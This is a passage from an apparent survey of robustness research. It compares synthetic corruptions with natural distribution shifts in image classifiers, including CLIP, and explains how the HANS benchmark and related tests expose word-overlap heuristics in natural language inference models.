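Robustness to some single corruptions predicted robustness to natural changes better than the average over all corruptions did. Robustness to brightness changes, measured on the published ImageNet-C files, had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 with robustness on ObjectNet. But the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.11 when Taori and colleagues applied the brightness change with their own program, without saving the images to disk. They suspect that JPEG compression affects such comparisons.

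Training on a corruption may not make a network more robust to natural changes, even if robustness to the two is correlated. One network in the collection had trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy on test pictures with altered saturation, while an ordinary network lost 12. On runs of video frames it lost 18 points, and the ordinary network lost 19. Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues think this was largely because more accurate models do better on both, which the earlier study didn't fully account for.

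One exception was training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures, which raised its accuracy on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames by 6.3 points and gave it an effective robustness of 5.4 points. These frames come from YouTube, so they have probably been heavily compressed too, which may explain the gain. But compression doesn't explain why training on greyscale pictures also helped. None of these gains held consistently on the other natural sets.

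### Paintings, real blur, shopfronts and clothes

In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues objected that existing natural test sets change many things at once, in ways nobody has specified. They built four new test sets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that they found on Flickr by searching for an ImageNet class name plus the word "blurry". The other two, StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed, come with their own training images and change one thing at a time.

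Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, the training method that did well on ImageNet-C. It feeds each training picture through a network that normally outputs a near copy of its input, such as one that compresses and restores pictures. As the picture passes through, DeepAugment damages the network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output is oddly distorted, but the object is still recognizable. The classifier trains on these pictures along with the clean ones. The choice of network seems to matter little, since they got a similar result on ImageNet-R with small networks whose weights were random.

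The table gives error rates in percent. The network is a ResNet-50 in every row except the last. The blur column averages the four ImageNet-C blurs.

| Training | Ordinary photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C blurs | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K (10 times the data) | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
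| Pictures repainted in artistic styles | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points but left the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. Neither method trains on any of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions or on paintings.

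The ten networks that Hendrycks and colleagues compared also ranked in nearly the same order on the ImageNet-C blurs as on real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Four of them, however, have errors between 54.2% and 54.8% on real blur, which is too close to rank them with only 1,000 pictures. The size of a network's gain on artificial blur was a poorer guide to its gain on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on artificial blur by 20 points but on real blur by only 7. The larger network reduced the two errors by 7 and 4.4 points, so a much bigger share of its gain carried over to real blur. Mintun and colleagues had seen gains from altered training pictures shrink in the same way on unfamiliar corruptions.

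Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world corruptions. They have good evidence for blur, but they did not collect real fog, snow or sensor noise, so the claim rests on analogy for most of the 15 corruptions.

The results for shopfronts were very different. Networks learned to recognize 20 kinds of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from 200,000 Google StreetView pictures. All the training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new type of camera. Each test set changed the year, the camera or the country. The error rates are again in percent.

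| Training | Same conditions | France | 2018 | 2017 | Old camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 56.7 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 28.6 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 28.0 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
| Artistic styles | 29.9 | 59.3 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 |

Changing the year or camera had little effect on the error for StreetView pictures of shops, but moving from the United States to France doubled it. No training method helped much with the French pictures, and DeepAugment made the results on them slightly worse. French shops have different architecture and storefront designs, and distorting pictures of American shops doesn't reproduce those differences. Hendrycks and colleagues could only test methods that alter the training pictures, because they could keep each copy of the StreetView data for just 30 days.

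In DeepFashion Remixed, networks identify the clothes in a photograph, and the test sets change the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. The standard network's score (mean average precision, out of 100) fell from 77.6 under the training conditions to 55.1 on average under the changed ones. Other methods raised both scores by similar amounts, so the gap stayed between 22 and 23.5 points for every method tested, including pretraining on more data and using a larger network.

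### How far the two studies disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks and present them as a refutation of Taori and colleagues. They were answering an early version of that study, which did not cover ImageNet-R. They also attribute to the study the hypothesis that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. In the later version, Taori and colleagues claim only that current methods are often, but not always, ineffective on natural shifts.

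Where the two studies measured the same thing, they largely agree. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 11.2 points with a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 with a ResNet-50, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation of 0.35 for ImageNet-R rises to 0.76 among models that used a robustness method other than adversarial training and no extra data.

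A possible explanation for these results is that gains carry over when a natural change affects the same image features as the corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix distort texture and fine detail. Real blur destroys fine detail, and a painted goldfish has the texture of paint, so a network that has learned to rely less on texture does better on both. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and background, and ImageNetV2 mostly has less typical examples of each class. Neither dataset mainly changes texture. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar explanation for ImageNet-R but add that texture can't explain everything, given the results for France.

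This makes the distinction between synthetic and natural shifts less useful. Real Blurry Images counts as a natural shift because nobody altered the photographs, but it is closer to ImageNet-C's blurs than to ObjectNet. The remaining disagreement is about whether an average over many corruptions measures robustness in general. The results for ObjectNet, shopfronts and clothes are all evidence against this. The shopfront and clothing results come from Hendrycks and colleagues themselves, who recommend testing on several shifts.

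### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C may be a poor selection. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros and colleagues tried to find a better one. They started with 40 candidate corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training on one helps with the other. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five of these are spatial changes, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained damage and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

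Next they drew thousands of random test sets from these categories and applied them to 21 networks. For each network they measured the loss of accuracy

$$R(f,P)=A_{\mathrm{ordinary}}(f)-A_P(f)$$

where $A_{\mathrm{ordinary}}$ is accuracy on ordinary pictures and $A_P$ is accuracy under shift P. They then correlated the loss on each random set with the loss on five natural sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

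| Corruptions in the set | Categories they come from | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories raised the average correlation even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions so that a few categories dominated a 12-corruption set, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both averaged about 0.70 or less. The new sets' advantage came from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2 the old sets had higher correlations, at least 0.85 compared with 0.785 for the 18-corruption sets. Laugros and colleagues had no explanation for this.

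Most of the difference between the correlation of 0.85 with ImageNetV2 and the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found probably comes from the measure of robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, which tends to be smaller for strong networks on both kinds of test. They state that such comparisons require networks with similar ordinary accuracy, and that theirs have it. But their 21 networks include a ResNet-18, which scores about 70% on ImageNet, and large ResNeXt networks pretrained on web images, a type that scores above 80%.

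The differences between selections are also small relative to the uncertainty. With only 21 networks, a measured correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. This experiment doesn't show that a varied and balanced set of corruptions would predict effective robustness, though choosing such a set is sensible advice.

### Why CLIP did better

Extra training data had brought only small gains on ImageNetV2, but the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021 lost about 6 points there, half the usual drop. They also lost much less than usual on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, without any training designed for corruptions.

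CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, their source, the captions, the written prompts CLIP uses for classification, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each picture with its own caption.

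To test whether training on captions makes a model more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained one network on the pictures with these captions, as CLIP is trained, and another of the same design on the same pictures with their class labels. Both fell on roughly the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model from OpenAI's trained text network made it more accurate, but no more robust than its accuracy predicted.

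The caption model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, against 48.7% for the label model, so this comparison depends on the line holding across a wide range of accuracy. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million pictures from YFCC without their captions. CLIP training on this collection does produce effective robustness. They then fine-tuned the network on 1.7 million of the pictures, which they labelled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names.

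| Trained on YFCC | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures first, then class labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The network without a language model had about the same effective robustness as CLIP. Captions still helped indirectly, because they let researchers collect millions of varied pictures without paying people to label them.

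The other possible causes did not explain the robustness either. In over a hundred experiments, changing the prompts raised effective robustness only when it also lowered accuracy, and the gain was about what mixing in random guesses would produce. Contrastive training on ImageNet produced little or no effective robustness. To assess the number of training images as a cause, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which training on random subsets of a dataset left effective robustness unchanged.

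The remaining factor is the source of the pictures. Fang and colleagues describe the better sources as more diverse, but their experiments compare whole collections, which differ in many ways besides diversity. A web collection might also help because its pictures closely resemble those in the test.

### Test pictures in the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Ordinary ImageNet test pictures were more likely to have near duplicates in ImageNet's training set (2.67%) than in LAION-400M (0.14%).

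To measure looser resemblance, they used a CLIP model to turn each picture into a list of numbers and compared the lists. Two pictures score close to 1 if they match in both subject and style. CLIP labelled 35% of sketches correctly when nothing in LAION resembled them much (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when LAION contained a duplicate. The similar pictures may not have caused the higher accuracy, since common and simple subjects may be easier both to recognize and to find on the web.

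Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed pictures from the training data and retrained CLIP. They first deleted duplicates within LAION, which halved it to about 200 million pictures and barely lowered accuracy. Removing the pictures most similar to the test set then lowered accuracy much faster than removing the same number at random. Removing the least similar pictures lowered accuracy only a little, even when half of the pictures were removed.

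These cuts of 50 to 150 million pictures were too crude to isolate the effect of near copies. The main experiment was more selective. For each test picture t, it removed every LAION picture x for which

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\mathrm{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

where s is the similarity score and z runs over the ImageNet training pictures. Afterwards no test picture had a closer match in LAION than it had in ImageNet. If near copies were the main reason for CLIP's success on sketches and renditions, its accuracy should have collapsed. Instead it fell only marginally on the corresponding test sets, so most of CLIP's advantage survived.

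The experiment equalizes how similar the closest training image is to each test image, but not how many training images are reasonably similar. ImageNet has a few drawings, while LAION may keep a great many that are no closer to a given test sketch than ImageNet's closest drawing. A model trained on thousands of drawings of other dogs could do well on a sketch of a dog without having been trained on a near copy of it, but sketches would hardly be out-of-distribution for that model.

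Ruling this out requires removing all drawings from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sets out to do this by labelling sample pictures as natural, ambiguous or renditions and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then sorts the 200 million pictures into two clean collections, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. Like an ImageNet network, a CLIP model trained only on photographs has seen almost no sketches before it is tested on them, but it has learned from far more photographs.

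Results from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the kind of pictures used in pretraining affects error on ImageNet-R. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, whose makers also tried to exclude drawings and paintings, lowered a ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion Instagram pictures, where artistic renditions are common, lowered its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. The Instagram collection is also much larger, so the comparison can't show whether the kind of pictures or their number made the difference.

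CLIP also does well on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Both contain only photographs, so drawings in the training data can't easily explain these results. The choice of baseline is a likelier explanation. Shi and colleagues found that most of the apparent advantage of models trained on LAION disappeared when they also measured ordinary accuracy on pictures from the models' own training source.

### Adapting CLIP to corrupted and natural test sets

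Recent work on test-time adaptation provides another comparison between corruptions and natural shifts. Kim and colleagues add a second image network to steady CLIP's predictions. They report results for the same CLIP model on ImageNet-C at its highest severity and on four natural test sets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method gains over CLIP without adaptation.

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
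|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| TDA | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Mint | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BATCLIP | 5.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −5.0 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 12.4 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Mint and BATCLIP, two earlier ways of adapting CLIP, score about the same on ImageNet-C. On the natural test sets, Mint helps on all of them, while BATCLIP makes no difference on three and loses 5 points on sketches. Tent barely helps on these corruptions but gains 4.3 points on renditions. Someone choosing by ImageNet-C score would have ranked BATCLIP above Mint and got a worse classifier for sketches.

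The methods adapt to each test set separately, so the table compares how well a procedure works in different settings. It doesn't test whether a model that has become robust to noise is also robust on paintings.

The new method's gains on natural sets are about a quarter to a half of its gain on ImageNet-C. Some of these gains may reflect better overall accuracy, since the method combines two networks. The method gains 5.5 points on brightness changes, the mildest of the 15 corruptions for CLIP, which is close to its gains on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It gains 14.9 points on Gaussian noise. Kim and colleagues do not report these methods' accuracy on clean ImageNet images, so their results can't show how much of the improvement is effective robustness.

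## How HANS tests for heuristics in natural language inference

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Its sentences are short and use everyday words, but they differ sharply from the training data because a shortcut that usually worked in training no longer does.

### The MNLI dataset

The models first tested on HANS had learned the task from MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its premises came from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. For each premise, a paid worker wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that must be false (contradiction). This produced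 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Four more workers labelled each test pair, and the majority label became the official one. Individual workers agreed with it 89% of the time.

MNLI contains its own test of distribution shift, since five of its ten genres appear only in the test data. The best model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone scored 72.3% on the genres it was trained on and 72.1% on the new ones. These similar scores may not show good external validity, because the same group of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, under similar instructions. If their habits left clues to the labels, the clues would be in both parts of the test.

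### Models that see only the hypothesis

Whether "The porch is new" follows from a premise depends on the premise, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which gets about 35% on MNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier that reached 53.9% on genres found in the training data and 52.3% on new genres. On SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions, it reached 67.0%.

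The clues come from ways of writing hypotheses quickly. Workers often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "no" or "never", a neutral hypothesis by adding a reason or an adjective, and an entailment by replacing "dog" with "animal". In SNLI even "sleeping" points to contradiction, because it conflicts with almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word w gives away a label l:

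$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(w,l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

If the probability of a label given a word in the hypothesis is close to 1, that word alone nearly determines the label. "Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" tested a classifier that sees only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published model with access to both sentences scored 80.6%.

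Hypothesis-only classifiers have become a routine check on new datasets, including a Hebrew one in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that they also reach high accuracy when language models write the hypotheses.

It is less clear how much models that see both sentences depend on these clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the MNLI test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues, but 64.1% is still far above chance, so the model must also have been using the premise.

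Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting premises so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, for example, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, correctly labelled 73% of 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, but only 42% of those whose label changed from neutral to entailment. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that a model could do well while ignoring the premise, not that it does so. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and found that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and dataset.

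### Stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 of a strong model's mistakes and attributed 29 to word overlap, more than to any other cause. The model tended to predict entailment when the sentences shared many words and neutral when they shared few. They then wrote programs that generate many sentence pairs to test for six weaknesses. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two models with the highest MNLI scores, one by Nie and Bansal and one by Chen and colleagues.

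| Test | How the program makes the pairs | Nie and Bansal | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | – | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Antonyms | replaces a word with its opposite | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Numbers | changes a quantity, or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2 | 30.3 |
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5 | 52.4 |
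| Length | adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2 | 63.7 |
| Spelling | misspells a word in the hypothesis | 51.1 | 68.3 |

Adding a statement that is always true cannot change whether one sentence implies another, so the correct labels stay the same. In the antonym test, every pair is a contradiction, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", which differ by only one word. When the models were wrong, they mostly predicted entailment.

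Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" in their negation test to push models towards contradiction, but the models made more wrong predictions of neutral, not of contradiction. The added phrase, "and false is not true", also brings in other new words, which lower the overlap between the sentences. This apparently affected the models more than the negation did.

Models can also fail stress tests for different reasons. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned trained models on a few examples from each test. After 100 examples, one model closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and on negation, while its MNLI accuracy stayed high. Those failures came mainly from something the training data lacked. Fine-tuning hardly helped with spelling errors, which suggests a weakness in the models. On the number test, the gap also closed after 100 examples, but MNLI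 accuracy fell. Three simple rules score over 80% on that test, so the model had probably learned such rules rather than arithmetic.

### The three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They started with specific shortcuts that a model might have learned, then built sentence pairs on which each shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Heuristic | The premise implies any hypothesis that is ... | Right | Wrong |
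|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | built from words in the premise | The judge was paid by the actor → The actor paid the judge | The actor was paid by the judge → The actor paid the judge |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

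The heuristics are nested, because every grammatical unit in the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run contains only words from the premise.

Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs to which each heuristic applies and checked how often it gives the right label.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
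|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model may not learn much about word order even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction. Getting all 261 wrong would lower its training accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so training would do little to correct these errors.

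### How the pairs are built

HANS consists of pairs that a program generates from templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for nouns, verbs and other words. One of them is

$$\text{The } N_1\ P\ \text{the } N_2\ V\ \not\rightarrow\ \text{The } N_2\ V$$

where the N's are nouns, P is a preposition, V is a verb and the crossed arrow means "does not imply". Filling the gaps gives "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned". Each heuristic has ten templates, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 pairs from each template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

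Templates let McCoy and colleagues rule out some other explanations for errors. They chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly in either order, because a model could reject "The book read the student" for being absurd. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the grammatical patterns the templates need. They also kept the three parts separate, so a lexical overlap pair never falls under one of the narrower heuristics. The hypotheses alone seem to contain little information about the labels, since *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier scored between 48% and 50% on the three parts, no better than chance.

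Entailment means the same in HANS as in MNLI, but word overlap is a much less reliable sign of it in HANS. Among examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 89% are labeled entailment in MNLI's training set and 50% in HANS.

### Scoring two labels

Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in many of its pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But someone who says only that the judge helped the actor usually implies that the actor didn't help the judge, which suggests contradiction.

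To score a model, McCoy and colleagues take its most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They could instead have added the probabilities of neutral and contradiction and compared the total with entailment. If a model assigns 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, its top label is entailment, but non-entailment totals 60%. The choice made little difference because the models almost always assigned more than 50% to a single label.

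The overall accuracy on HANS is the average of the accuracies on its two halves:

$$A=\tfrac12\,(A_{\text{entailment}}+A_{\text{non-entailment}})$$

A model that always answers "entailment" gets 100% on the half of HANS where that answer is correct and 0% on the other half, which averages to 50%. A model that guesses at random also gets about 50% overall, but it does so by scoring about 50% on each half. The first model answers exactly as one relying on the heuristics would, while the second shows no sign of them, so the two halves need separate scores.

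### What the first models did

McCoy and colleagues tested four models. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN uses the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT, the strongest model of the time, was first trained on a large amount of other text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI test set | 72 | 77 | 67 | 84 |
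| *Entailment is correct* | | | | |
| Lexical overlap | 99 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Subsequence | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Constituent | 97 | 99 | 93 | 98 |
| *Non-entailment is correct* | | | | |
| Lexical overlap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Constituent | 3 | 1 | 11 | 16 |

All four models were nearly perfect where the heuristics give the right answer and mostly below 10% where they give the wrong one. Their overall scores of 50% to 55% would look like guessing on their own. BERT still shows this pattern after standard training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with large variation between training runs. Larger language models do better. GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS overall without further training in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025).

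BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates, which its averages don't show. It was right on 39% of non-entailed pairs with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It was right on 0% of pairs in which the subject and object swapped places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". For conditional premises, it got about half of the pairs right when the hypothesis was the "if" clause, but none when the hypothesis was the main clause.

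The 39% overstates how well BERT handled conjunctions. On lexical overlap pairs where a conjunction supports the hypothesis, BERT was right only 77% of the time, its lowest score on any entailed template. It answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the conjunction pairs where that was correct and for 23% of those where it was wrong. Some of its success came from rejecting hypotheses more often when the premise had a conjunction.

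BERT can probably tell subjects from objects, even though it fails when they are swapped. Earlier tests had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires this distinction. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that the examples in MNLI did not show clearly how word order affects inference. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data removed most of the errors, which supports this explanation.

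### How people did

McCoy and colleagues tested whether HANS is too hard by giving some of its pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and to three linguists who did not know the project. The 95 workers who passed a set of easy check questions were right 76% of the time, and the linguists 97%. Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. Some of its sentences resemble ones that psychologists use to study misreading, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", which leads some readers to believe that Jerry played the violin.

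People's errors followed a different pattern from the models'. The workers scored 75% when entailment was correct and 77% when it was not, while BERT scored above 94% on every part of the entailed half and at most 16% on any part of the non-entailed half. Someone who relied on the heuristics would have made nearly all their mistakes on non-entailed pairs, so the workers' mistakes look more like the result of haste or confusing sentences. The results exclude 105 other workers who failed the check questions, so they describe only the more careful half of the group.

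### What a failure proves

A model that always applies one of the heuristics will answer "entailment" to every HANS pair that the heuristic covers, so it will score 0% on the non-entailed ones. But a low score does not prove that a model uses the heuristic, because other rules can produce the same answers. For instance, a model might predict entailment whenever two sentences seem similar enough in meaning, or whenever it finds no clear sign of a conflict. McCoy and colleagues therefore describe the models' behaviour as consistent with the heuristics.

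The errors may also arise because HANS sentences are unlike those in the training data. *A Generative Approach* notes that the two sentences in a training pair are often 20 or 30 words long and share only a word or two, while those in a HANS pair are short and share nearly all their words. This unfamiliarity could push a model towards whichever label it tends to predict when the two sentences look alike, but it would not explain on its own why nearly all the errors go in one direction.

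Tests on human-written sentences help narrow this down. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs grouped by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Accuracy on entailed pairs (%) | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
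| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| Above 0% and below 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |

The failure that HANS revealed also occurs with natural sentences, so the templates did not create it. But it nearly disappears when the hypothesis contains a word that is not in the premise. BERT's rule thus seems closer to "no new words means entailment" than to "many shared words mean entailment". When the two sentences share few words, BERT has the opposite bias and labels many entailed hypotheses as not entailed.

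A model may also contain more than one way of solving the task. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) compared cut-down versions of a single network trained on MNLI. Their scores ranged from 84.1% to 85.8% on MNLI, but from 52.2% to 86.4% on one type of HANS pair. The parts that mattered most in the versions that relied on heuristics also tended to appear in those that generalized well. The same parts can therefore support both kinds of behaviour, so it may be too simple to ask whether such a network "has" the heuristic.

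HANS does not estimate how often a model will be wrong in use. BERT's 16% on non-entailed overlap pairs is the average of its scores on five templates, which were 0%, 0%, 18%, 25% and 39%. If a second subject-object swap had replaced the conjunctions, the average would have been about 9%. Generating more pairs from the same templates would not make either figure more representative of ordinary language. Fully overlapping pairs are also rare in MNLI, at 0.6% of the training set, which is why a model can fail half of HANS and still do well on MNLI. They may be much more common in other uses, such as checking summaries against their sources, where sentences often reuse the source's words in a different order.

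### Contrast sets

Another design starts from existing test examples instead of a suspected heuristic. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to change test examples slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right:

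$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in C_k}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

where K is the number of sets and $C_k$ is the k-th set, including its original example.

They made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them a standard NLI dataset. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, with a consistency of 77.8%. A parser did much worse. It had to work out, for instance, that "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones, and got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. It mostly gave the same answer whatever followed "with". People did about as well on edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%), though their score fell by 6.8 points on one reading test.

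Contrast sets keep the vocabulary and style of the original data, so unfamiliar sentences are a less likely cause of failure than in HANS. They take more work to build, typically one to three minutes of an expert's time per example. HANS tests for shortcuts chosen in advance, but failures on a contrast set can't be traced to a particular shortcut unless the experts record what each edit was meant to test.

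Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets, like other challenge sets, have "only negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model has not learned the task but cannot confirm that it has. A model could label all 30,000 HANS pairs correctly and still reject valid hypotheses that share few words with the premise, because HANS contains no such hypotheses.

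## Whether gains on HANS extend to other language tests

Once researchers know that a model relies on word overlap, they can change its training until it does well on HANS. The model should then also do better on types of sentences that HANS does not contain if it has learned how word order affects inference, but not if it has learned only HANS's templates.

### Training on pairs like those in HANS

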